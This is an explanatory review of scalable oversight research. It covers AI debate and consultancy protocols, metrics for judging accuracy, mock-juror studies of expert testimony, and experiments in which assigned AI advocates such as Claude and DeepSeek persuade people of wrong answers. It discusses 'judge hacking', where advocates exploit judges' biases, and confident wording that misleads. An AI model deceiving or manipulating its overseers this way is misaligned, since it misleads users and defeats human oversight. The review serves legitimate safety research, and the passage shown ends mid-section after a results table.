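# Can lay people judge arguments made by capable AI advocates?

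## What the judge is asked to do, and how success is measured

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In ordinary training, people score a model's answers, and the model learns to produce whatever scores well. This works only as long as they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that once people can't, the same training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

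A person can listen to AI systems argue about an answer and then give a verdict, much as a juror does after hearing expert witnesses, instead of checking the answer directly. This person is a lay adjudicator, or "judge" for short, meaning someone with no expertise in the question. An advocate, which may be an AI system or another person, argues for one answer whether or not it is true. The expertise gap is the difference between what the advocates and the judge know or can work out. The evidence on how well people do this job is scattered across studies of mock jurors, people in conversation with a single persuasive AI, and human judges of debates.

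### The debate game and its assumption

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the best-known version of the idea. Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. Developers would train a model by having it play this game against itself, as programs have learned Go, with the judge's verdict as the score. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

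The method depends on an assumption stated by Irving and his co-authors, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent that opens with a false answer should expect its opponent to expose it, and honesty is the best way to win. If it fails, the same training produces an agent that is very good at winning while arguing for false answers.

A weak judge may be enough because an opponent can narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. Suppose one agent misstates how many prime numbers lie below a million. The judge can't count them, but the opponent can demand separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two counts add up to the wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong. The opponent picks that half and demands a further split. After about twenty rounds, they are disputing only whether one particular number is prime, and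 the judge has had to do only some addition and a single check. Irving and colleagues show more generally that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who hears one unopposed argument can settle only questions in NP, the class where a correct answer comes with a short proof that is easy to check. They offer this as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and real agents don't play perfectly.

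Their one experiment had no human judge either. Two game-playing programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw only those pixels. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels, and picked the honest program's digit 88.9 per cent of the time from six pixels chosen by the programs. Some of that gain comes from an easier task, because in the debates the classifier only had to choose between two digits instead of ten (though the dishonest program could argue for whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best). In a harder variant, the dishonest program didn't have to name its digit in advance and won if the classifier chose any wrong digit. The honest program won 74.4 per cent of those games, which is a fairer comparison with the 59.4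 per cent from random pixels.

Irving and colleagues describe several difficulties with human judges. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They may have to approve a logical step full of words they don't understand, or follow a debate of a hundred statements when they can only keep a few in mind. They are also supposed to rule against an advocate if one of its points is refuted, even if its other points were appealing, and they may find this unnatural. The rule matters because a short debate explores only one of the many possible lines of argument. If an advocate could lose on that line and still win on general impression, it would have little reason to choose its points honestly.

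Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. It can help a judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out to reach verdicts well beyond their unaided reasoning. But it leaves a judge who welcomes anything that flatters the bias worse off than before, because the debaters' best strategy is then to flatter it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it, but they call this only an intuition. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call this failure "judge hacking" when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases. An advocate that does this wins through the judge's predictable errors and doesn't need the better case.

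Psychologists think an argument can persuade people either through its content or through surface cues, such as the speaker's fluency, confidence, credentials or number of points. People rely more on these cues when the material is difficult, when time is short, or when they don't much care about the outcome.

### One question, three procedures

A homeowner wants to knock out the wall between the kitchen and the living room, and needs to know whether it holds up the floor above. It does. The homeowner doesn't know that, and can't read the building's drawings, which only the AI advocates have. (When experimenters let only the advocates see the source material, they create what researchers call an information asymmetry. It is the laboratory's usual substitute for a real expertise gap: the advocates know more, though they may not think better.)

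In a **debate**, one advocate argues that the wall carries the floor and another that it is only a partition. The second points out that the wall sounds hollow. The first replies that timber-framed walls sound hollow whether or not they carry a load, and that the joists upstairs meet on top of this one, and suggests lifting a floorboard to check. The homeowner can do that even without being able to understand the drawings. In the original proposal, both agents choose their answers and may even agree. Experimenters usually assign the sides, so that one advocate has to argue for a false answer, because they want to see whether the judge still picks the true answer when an opponent argues hard against it.

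In a **consultancy** there is one advocate, and a coin toss decides which answer it argues for. The homeowner can question it, but nobody argues the other side. Half the time it explains about the joists, and otherwise it argues that the wall is a partition without mentioning them. Michael and colleagues devised this as a baseline for debate. The even odds make the two comparable, since the judge in a debate between a right and a wrong answer also starts from fifty-fifty. They also meant it to represent a worst case of training on human scores, in which the adviser is outright dishonest whenever it is assigned the wrong answer.

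In an **open consultancy**, the single AI studies the drawings, chooses an answer and argues for it, and the homeowner accepts or rejects that answer. This is much closer to how people use chatbots. The adviser is often right. In the experiments reported in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), it chose correctly on 88 per cent of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84 per cent of questions without such a text, and 71 per cent of questions involving images. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) traces a stricter sense of the term to a 2024 proposal by Roger, in which developers also train the adviser on the judge's verdicts. This training would make the adviser better at winning acceptance, and so a harder baseline to beat. Neither Kenton's group nor Recchia's trained its adviser this way.

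### Measuring a judge

A useful judge is persuaded when the advocate is right and unpersuaded when the advocate is wrong, so resistance to persuasion is not enough. A homeowner who wrongly believes a wall is a partition, and whom no argument can sway, will bring down the ceiling by removing it. One who believes whatever the adviser says is no safer. Measuring how far people's opinions shifted is therefore of little use until the results are separated by whether the advocate was right.

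Some of the judges' final accuracy comes from what they already knew, so experimenters record a verdict both before and after the arguments. A change from a correct to an incorrect verdict is a harmful reversal, and a change the other way is a beneficial reversal. If both are counted as shares of all verdicts, accuracy afterwards equals accuracy before, plus beneficial reversals, minus harmful ones. If 60 of 100 judges are right before the arguments and 60 are right after, perhaps nobody changed their verdict, or perhaps 20 changed in each direction. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half their judges to begin with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one, so that verdicts could change in both directions.

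The rate of harmful reversals, in which a judge switches from a correct verdict to a wrong one, depends on which sessions are counted. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views, harmful reversals occurred in 22.9 per cent of all consultancy sessions. But only 63.4 per cent of those sessions began with a correct verdict, so the rate among sessions where a harmful reversal was possible was about 36 per cent.

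Truth advantage is how much more often a true case persuades judges than a false one does. Judges can become less accurate even when it is positive. In the same experiment, the consultant argued against the judge's first verdict in 223 sessions. It changed the judge's mind in 62 of the 83 sessions where the judge had started out wrong (74.7 per cent), and in 71 of the 140 where the judge had started out right (50.7 per cent). That is a truth advantage of 24 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 per cent. Because more judges had started out right than wrong, false cases changed more verdicts than true ones did.

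Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a version of truth advantage that uses the judge's stated probabilities:

$$\text{score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives to the advocate's answer when the advocate argues for the truth, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability when it argues for the falsehood. They needn't add up to one, because they come from separate conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A positive difference means that an AI trained to win the judge's belief does better by telling the truth, which is what a training method has to achieve.

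Then there is confidence. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right: of all the verdicts given with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should be correct. Calibration alone is cheap, though. On evenly balanced questions, someone who tosses a coin and always reports 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone. The Brier score takes in accuracy and confidence together. It is the average squared gap between the confidence $p_i$ that a judge puts on a verdict and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

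$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

- 90 per cent sure and right: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 90 per cent sure and wrong: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

A lower Brier score is better, and a judge who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Rahman and colleagues report 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Given the size of these numbers, they probably used this form of the score. If so, judges who heard a single consultant would have scored better by answering 50 per cent every time. Some researchers sum the squared error over both possible answers, which doubles every score, so the form used in each experiment needs to be checked before scores are compared.

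Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by a harsher rule, which takes the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer and subtracts 0.05 for every extra round the judge asked for. Even odds score −1, and putting 99 per cent on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Both this rule and the Brier score give judges a reason to report their actual confidence.

### What deference would have scored

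A judge who accepts whatever the advocate says scores 50 per cent in a consultancy, because a coin toss decides whether the advocate argues for the right answer. In an open consultancy with an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time, the same judge scores 80 per cent without doing any more work.

Now take someone with real discernment, who accepts 90 per cent of true cases and rejects 40 per cent of false ones.

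| Judge | Consultancy (advocate right 50%) | Open consultancy (adviser right 80%) | Open consultancy (adviser right 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Accepts 90% of true cases, rejects 40% of false ones | 65% | 80% | 87.5% |

The discerning judge is 15 points ahead in the consultancy, level with blind trust when the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, and well behind it at 95 per cent. In general, if the adviser is right with frequency $q$, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of its true cases and rejects a share $r$ of its false ones, accuracy is $qa + (1-q)r$. That beats deference only when

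$$\frac{r}{1-a} > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

To do better than deferring to an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time, the judge must reject false cases at more than four times the rate of true ones. If the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, the rate must be more than nineteen times as high. Deference therefore becomes harder to beat as the adviser improves, even if the judge's skill stays the same.

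Judges' accuracy means little unless we know how they would have scored by simply deferring to the AI. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate, because the advocate is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues chose a harder comparison, testing whether people could do better than the model alone on questions it answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. They told participants that the model was mostly but not always correct.

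A judge who simply defers to the AI can be accurate without providing any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine such a procedure, OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. This would score very well on accuracy with today's mostly truthful models, but if developers trained a model on the verdicts, its false answers would earn the same reward as its true ones. Kenton and colleagues saw something close to this in open consultancy, with AI models standing in for human judges. The adviser convinced the judges about equally often whether the answer it had chosen was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues therefore also report accuracy separately for the questions the adviser got wrong, because those are the only ones on which a judge can do better than the adviser.

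## How jurors weigh expert witnesses they cannot check

Courts faced the expertise gap long before AI developers did. In 1901 Learned Hand, an American lawyer who later became one of the country's best-known judges, asked how a jury could choose between two experts whose experience was "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Jurors need experts because they lack the experts' knowledge, but that same lack makes it hard for them to tell which expert is right. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025), a review of research on this problem, opens with the lawsuits over the weed killer Roundup. In trial after trial, scientists have contradicted each other about whether Roundup causes non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a type of cancer. Some juries have sided with the plaintiffs and others with Monsanto, the manufacturer.

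Real juries are hard to study mainly because nobody can check whether their verdicts are right. Psychologists therefore invent a trial, change one feature of it, and see whether the verdicts of volunteers ("mock jurors") change too. Such an experiment can show that something irrelevant sways people, but usually not how often they reach the truth, because the invented case has no true answer.

### Credentials and jargon

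In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 people from around Princeton, New Jersey, an hour-long videotape of a trial adapted from real cases. A worker claimed that PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. The company admitted he had been in contact with PCBs, so the jurors only had to decide whether the chemicals had caused his cancer. All the evidence on that point came from two professors, one for each side, and nobody cross-examined either.

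The experimenters expected jurors to rely on a witness's credentials when they couldn't follow his science. They filmed four versions of testimony by the plaintiff's expert, varying his language and his credentials. In two versions he used terms like "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy", and in the other two he talked about liver disease and diseases of the immune system. The scripts had almost the same number of words, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed the same information. His credentials were either impressive (degrees from famous universities, 45 articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal) or modest (degrees from obscure colleges, a post at a large state university and far fewer articles). The company's expert always had impressive credentials and spoke in jargon.

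| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors voting for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Complex testimony, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Complex testimony, weaker credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Simple testimony, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Simple testimony, weaker credentials | 83% | 70% |

When the testimony was complex, the expert with strong credentials did much better with exactly the same arguments. When it was simple, the expert with weaker credentials did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

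Researchers often cite this experiment, but it was small. Each version had only 12 to 16 jurors, and the 91 and 64 per cent correspond to 11 jurors out of 12 and 10 out of 16. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for that difference, but Fisher's exact test, the method they name, gives roughly 0.18 for those counts, so the difference in verdicts could easily be due to chance. The jurors' estimates of causation are better evidence, since the gap between 96 and 49 is very large. They still call for some caution, because the experimenters assigned jurors to versions in 19 groups of two to eight rather than individually.

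Jargon also seems to have helped the eminent expert, who won more votes with it than without it. Cooper and colleagues hadn't predicted this and had no good explanation for it. The result is also hard to reconcile with a press release from the NSF (1995), the American science agency that funded the research, in which a member of the team described the most effective witness as one with strong credentials who used simple language. According to the same release, jurors thought less of highly paid experts, whom they saw as hired guns.

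Inattention doesn't explain the results, because the jurors averaged 7.3 correct answers on ten true-or-false questions, nearly all about what the experts had said. Remembering much of the testimony didn't equip them to assess it. It is reasonable to trust a better-qualified scientist when one can't follow the chemistry, because better-qualified scientists may well be right more often. This reasoning is weaker in a lawsuit, where each side picks an expert who supports it. In a debate where the experimenter assigns each advocate an answer, an advocate's credentials don't indicate which answer is true.

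### Experience, testing and flawed research

Examiners who match fingerprints or bite marks rely largely on their own judgement, so it matters whether anyone has tested how often they are right. In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues (2016) varied whether such testing had been done, the examiner's background and experience, and the sophistication of the technology. They ran an online experiment and then a realistic jury simulation with actual jurors and people eligible for jury service. Experience had a strong and consistent effect on how convincing participants found the evidence, while sophisticated technology had none. Scientific testing made some difference online but none in the simulation, which is worrying because the simulation was closer to a courtroom. A long career is weak evidence of accuracy on its own, because an examiner who seldom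 finds out the true answer can make the same mistake for decades.

In *Jurors' perceptions of Forensic Science Expert Witnesses* (2018), jurors said they based a witness's credibility on academic qualifications, confidence in answering questions, demeanour and being a government employee.

Jurors may miss flaws in an expert's research even when they are told how it was done. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), McAuliff and Duckworth gave 223 Californians a 16-page summary of a child abuse trial, in which a psychologist testified for the defence about an experiment on how suggestible children are. The experiment had four versions. One was sound, one had no control group to compare the results with, one had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could have produced the result), and one let the researchers' expectations influence the outcome. Jurors rated the sound version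 above the one without a control group, but no higher than the other two.

McAuliff and Duckworth also told some jurors that a peer-reviewed journal had published the research. This affected judgements of guilt only when the control group was missing, and it made the defendant look more guilty, although the research was part of his defence. The researchers had expected people who missed a subtle flaw to treat publication as a sign of quality. Fewer than 30 people read each of the eight versions of the trial, so this unexpected result may be noise.

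Missing even the obvious flaw would not have been surprising, because in survey results Hans cites, only 60 per cent of American adults could say why a scientific study needs a control group. A more recent experiment, *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, found that the quality of research methods had no effect on judgements of guilt. However, participants read short online summaries in which the research always pointed towards innocence and no opponent attacked it. The researchers warn against concluding that quality doesn't matter in court.

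Debate rests on the hope that an opponent will point out flaws that jurors can't find themselves. The evidence on opposing experts is mixed. Hans describes an experiment by Levett and Kovera in which an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the first expert whether that expert's research was good or bad. Such an effect lowers trust without helping jurors tell good research from bad. In an experiment by Mitchell and Garrett, a defence expert could neutralise fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor to judge, or that it ruled the defendant out. Explaining the method and its error rates worked less well. A third team found that testimony about the limits of firearms examination weakened the prosecution's firearms evidence. But a false rebuttal might have worked just as well in any of these cases.

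Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, came closer to measuring accuracy, because they gave one side's expert better research than the other's and counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the stronger science. All their mock jurors heard a cross-examination about the experts' credentials and similar matters. Half also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker expert's research, and these jurors were better at distinguishing the stronger research from the weaker and reached more accurate individual verdicts. In the group discussions that followed, talk about credentials sometimes helped jurors who favored the accurate verdict persuade the others. The benefit of exposing flaws is encouraging for debate, but a large reservation is that only the weaker research was attacked this way. A capable advocate for the wrong side would look for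 ways to attack the stronger research too, and Levett and Kovera's results suggest that this might work.

### Fitting the evidence into a story

According to the story model, developed by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors build a running account of what happened instead of adding up the points for each side. They draw on what they know about the world and about how stories usually go. They easily absorb evidence that fits their account and may leave out evidence that doesn't. A juror in the PCB trial who decided early that a careless company had poisoned a worker would readily take in the evidence about rats with tumours, but would be less receptive to the defence expert's reasons for doubting the link.

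Jurors draw partly on their own beliefs, so two people can build different stories from the same testimony. Hans cites research in which people's prior views about laboratory errors and tampering changed the weight they gave to a DNA match. Sympathy also affects how much people blame someone. Mark Alicke asked people about a speeding driver who had caused an accident. They blamed him more if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, though the accident was identical.

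Numbers are hard to fit into a story, and jurors may make too little of them or misread them. In DNA cases an expert often gives the random match probability, the chance that a person picked at random would match the sample from the crime scene. If this is 1 per cent, people tend to conclude that there is a 99 per cent chance the defendant is guilty, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose 10,000 people could have left the sample. About 100 of them would match by chance, so the match alone leaves the defendant as one suspect among roughly a hundred. The opposite error is to disregard the match because so many others would match, even though it rules out about 99 per cent of the possible suspects. Hans adds that people find a probability of 0.001 more impressive than "1 in 1,000", though the two are equal, so an expert can make a match seem stronger or weaker without saying anything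 false.

The story model may also explain why a fluent advocate is hard to resist, because a false account can be as coherent as a true one. In the 2018 research on forensic witnesses, jurors said that narrative testimony deepened their understanding, and the narrative form was a key reason they found a witness credible.

### How often juries agree with court judges

Real juries seem to do much better than these experiments suggest. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges to report the jury's verdict in trials they presided over and the verdict they would have given themselves. *The American Jury* (1966) reports that judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of criminal trials and 78 per cent of civil trials.

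Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated the exercise with 318 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. In both sets of figures, half of the hung juries are counted as convictions and half as acquittals.

| Criminal trials | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | Eisenberg and colleagues, 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
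| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the court judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

Local agreement rates ranged from 64 per cent in Washington to 89 per cent in Phoenix. In most disagreements, the jury acquitted someone the court judge would have convicted. Eisenberg and colleagues attributed this mainly to juries' higher threshold for conviction. When court judges rated the prosecution's evidence 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, juries convicted about half the time, while court judges would have convicted in 65 per cent of cases. At a rating of 5, the figures were nearly 80 per cent and over 90 per cent. Kalven and Zeisel had also suggested that jurors in close cases feel free to let values outside the law affect their verdict, an explanation that *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010)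 revisits.

Research of this kind regularly finds that the strength of the evidence predicts verdicts better than anything else. This is reassuring, but the finding is partly circular when jurors rate the evidence, because they filled in their questionnaires after reaching a verdict. The court judges' ratings are a better test because they rated the evidence before they knew the verdict.

Juries and court judges also don't disagree much more often in complicated trials. Hans infers from this that misunderstanding the evidence is not the main cause of disagreement, and closer studies of real trials give this view some support. In 50 Arizona civil trials where jurors could question the experts, only 5.8 per cent of their 257 questions concerned credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. So these jurors were attending to the substance of the testimony, though they may not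 have been able to resolve the issues it raised.

Richard Lempert looked at thirteen complex trials that scholars or journalists had examined closely, and rated eleven of the verdicts as moderately or highly defensible. In one of these trials, an asbestos case with several plaintiffs, an expert testified that their lung disease was progressive. The defence called nobody to explain that it varies from person to person, so the jury awarded damages as if all the plaintiffs would become as ill as the worst affected. Lempert blames the lawyers for this mistake.

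### Why agreement is not accuracy

A judge and a jury who both usually convict will often agree even if neither has listened to the evidence. Leaving out hung juries, judges in the 1950s data would have convicted 83.5 per cent of defendants, and juries convicted 67.9 per cent. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculates that verdicts handed out at random at those rates would have matched 62 per cent of the time. Judges and juries actually agreed in 80 per cent of those trials. In the later trials they agreed 77 per cent of the time, and the rate expected by chance was again 62 per cent.

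Agreement still says something about accuracy. Suppose that the jury and the court judge are each right with probability $p$ and that their errors are unrelated. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $A$ is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 77 per cent gives an accuracy of 87 per cent, and one of 80 per cent gives 89 per cent. (The equation has a second solution, in which both are usually wrong, but Spencer uses the higher one.) These figures are probably too high, because the jury and the court judge hear the same witnesses and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If they agree in 77 of 100 trials and their errors are unrelated, both are right in about 75 trials and both are wrong in about 2. If a misleading expert often fools both, they might both be right in 67 and both be wrong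 in 10, and their average accuracy would be below 79 per cent.

The same problem weakens the argument from complicated trials. If court judges and jurors both understand less as the science gets harder, and both trust the witness with the better CV, they can agree with each other just as often even though they are right less often.

Court judges seem to share many of the weaknesses that psychologists find in jurors. Hans cites evidence that judges use the same mental shortcuts as people without legal training, and that only about 7 per cent of federal judges majored in science or technology. In one study, state court judges and law students rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their own opinions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, and list demeanour and fatigue among the weak or irrelevant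 cues that may affect human judgement.

Court judges are also supposed to keep unsound science away from the jury. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera describes asking judges whether they would admit an expert's research in a sexual harassment case. The research was either sound or had one of the flaws that McAuliff and Duckworth later used. McAuliff and Duckworth report that 17 per cent would have admitted the sound version, 17 per cent the version with a confound, 24 per cent the version with a risk of experimenter bias and 11 per cent the version with no control group. The judges were no more likely to admit sound research than flawed research. Yet nearly 80 per cent of court judges in a separate survey said that expert testimony was rarely too technical for them, which suggests that judges are poorly calibrated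 about how well they can assess it.

Spencer also used the ratings of evidence to estimate the two kinds of error separately, which requires stronger assumptions. On these estimates, juries in the later trials convicted 86 per cent of the defendants who were guilty and 25 per cent of those who were not, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points on the second figure. The difference of about 61 points is the prosecution's truth advantage, in the terms used for AI advocates. The estimates also imply that around 73 per cent of the defendants were guilty, so a jury that believed every prosecutor would have been right 73 per cent of the time. The real juries were right an estimated 83 per cent of the time. They therefore did better than they would have by deferring to the prosecution, but by less than the agreement rates suggest, and the courts studied were not chosen as a representative sample.

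### How much the advocate matters

Jurors hear the evidence through lawyers, and some lawyers are better than others. Comparing their records is usually misleading because they have different clients. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) avoided this problem by using felony cases that the public defender's office in Las Vegas assigned to its lawyers at random. On average, clients of lawyers with ten years' experience spent 17 per cent less time behind bars than clients of lawyers in their first year. The law school a lawyer had attended made no statistically detectable difference.

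Other studies compare salaried public defenders with private lawyers whom the court appoints and pays. *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel* (Iyengar, 2007) used random assignment in 51 federal court districts and found that public defenders did significantly better. *Make-or-Buy* (Shem-Tov, 2019) compared co-defendants in San Francisco who had different kinds of lawyer, a division that was close to random. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22 per cent and the length of prison terms by 10 per cent.

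Lawyers' arguments to juries can't account for all of these results. Most American felony cases end in a guilty plea, so no jury decides them, and Abrams and Yoon found signs that differences in plea bargaining explain part of the gap in sentences. A veteran lawyer may know which offers to turn down. The comparisons also can't separate skill that brings out the truth from skill that hides it, since a good defender presumably gets shorter sentences for guilty clients as well as innocent ones.

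## One AI advocate that may be arguing for a falsehood

Unlike most jury researchers, researchers who study AI persuaders can choose questions with known answers, so they can count how often an argument led someone to the truth and how often away from it. In most of these experiments, the judge hears only one advocate, and nobody points out its mistakes.

### A quiz with a partner who might be lying

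Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 Americans for an online experiment with a ten-question quiz. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, a random draw decided whether the partner should argue for the right answer or the wrong one, so this was a consultancy, though the paper doesn't call it that. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They had three minutes per question.

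Each question offered two answers. Some questions were trivia, such as whether Darwin sailed on the Beagle. Others paired the right answer with an invented one (is the capital of Vanuatu Port Vila or "Port Alba"?). A third kind asked for a forecast, such as whether petrol in California would be cheaper in two weeks. The persuaders saw the correct answers to the first two kinds and the recent trend for the forecasts. Everyone earned £5. Bonuses of £10 went to the 50 most persuasive people, the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a partner, and the 25 most accurate who worked alone.

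Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6 per cent of the time when that answer was right and 45.7 per cent when it was wrong. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent, so Claude's lead was about three times as large for wrong answers. When the researchers dropped 12 questions that nearly everyone got right without a persuader, Claude's lead on right answers was no longer statistically significant, while its success rate with wrong ones rose to 50 per cent.

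| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the persuader pushed the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the persuader pushed the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
| Average of the two | 70.2% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 66.5% | 75.3% | 78.9% |

A judge who always deferred would have scored about 50 per cent, so these people were using some discernment. But they would have done just as well by ignoring their partner. Those who talked to Claude were also about 12 points more confident than those who worked alone, with slightly lower accuracy. (The slider ran from 0 to 100, and some people may not have read it as a probability.)

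Schoenegger and colleagues describe the changes in accuracy as gains and losses in earnings. But only the top scorers won a bonus, so a wrong answer only lowered a quiz taker's chance of winning £10. Everyone with a partner also heard both true and false arguments, so nobody's total pay reflects just one kind.

Most of the 43-point gap between 88.6 and 45.7 per cent would exist even if the persuader said nothing, because people working alone picked the right answer 70 per cent of the time and the wrong one 30 per cent. The factual questions allow a better estimate of the truth advantage. People working alone got roughly 80 per cent of these right. When Claude argued for the truth, it raised accuracy by about 14 points, which means it corrected some 70 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong. When it argued for a falsehood, it lowered accuracy by about 19 points, which means it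 turned roughly 24 per cent of the answers that would have been right into wrong ones. The difference is a truth advantage of around 46 points, though this is approximate because it compares different groups of people rather than each person's answers before and after the chat. Accuracy still fell a little overall, because there were four times as many right answers to change as wrong ones to correct. The COVID-19 consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues also found a truth advantage alongside a fall in overall accuracy.

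A follow-up with 559 new participants used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for a falsehood, so a partner equally likely to argue for either would lower accuracy by about 4.6 points on average. It outperformed the human persuaders only at misleading people. Because the participants and questions changed along with the model, the differences between the two models' results may not be due to the models alone.

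The human persuaders came from the first experiment and had argued about partly different questions. On the questions both models were given, Claude won slightly more agreement overall, but the difference was not statistically significant for true answers or for false ones taken separately.

### Sounding certain

Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, but length alone doesn't seem to explain Claude's success. Schoenegger and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups passes through a third factor. Message length was no longer statistically significant once they considered several factors together. The density of "maximizers", words like "absolutely" and "completely", accounted for part of Claude's advantage. The human persuaders also hedged about 40 per cent more often than the models. Psychologists use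 the term "confidence heuristic" for the tendency to believe whoever sounds surest.

This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody tested different wordings of the same argument, so maximizers may only accompany whatever persuades people. The word list also left out "definitely", which Claude uses repeatedly in the published sample chats. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a more suitable design, in which experimenters replace hedges such as "might" with phrases such as "without doubt" in otherwise identical AI explanations. If people do use this heuristic, it is a bad guide here, because the model gets the same instruction to sound helpful whichever answer it is arguing for.

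### Do people learn to resist?

Claude began the quiz about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders. Its success fell by roughly one point with each question while theirs stayed level, so by the tenth question its lead was about four points. The decline came from participants complying less with Claude's false arguments, as their compliance with its true ones held steady. This looks like the kind of learning we would want from a judge, and Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people may develop some natural resistance.

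There are reasons to doubt that people were learning to tell Claude's true arguments from its false ones. Quiz takers didn't see the correct answers until the end, so they could catch Claude lying only when they already knew better. Some evidently did, since people who had resisted one of its false arguments were less compliant afterwards. Knowledgeable people would tend to resist both early and late, which could explain this pattern, but then it should also have appeared with human persuaders, and it didn't. People may also have tired of Claude's style, which was more repetitive than the humans'. That would have had little effect on compliance with true arguments, because most people would have chosen the true answers anyway, so the steady compliance with those arguments is poor evidence of learning.

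*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people learn from an AI's record of being right or wrong. Students answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the experimenters counted how many students it persuaded.

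| Model's record in the first four conversations | Won over in the fifth, correct answers shown after each conversation | Won over in the fifth, no answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

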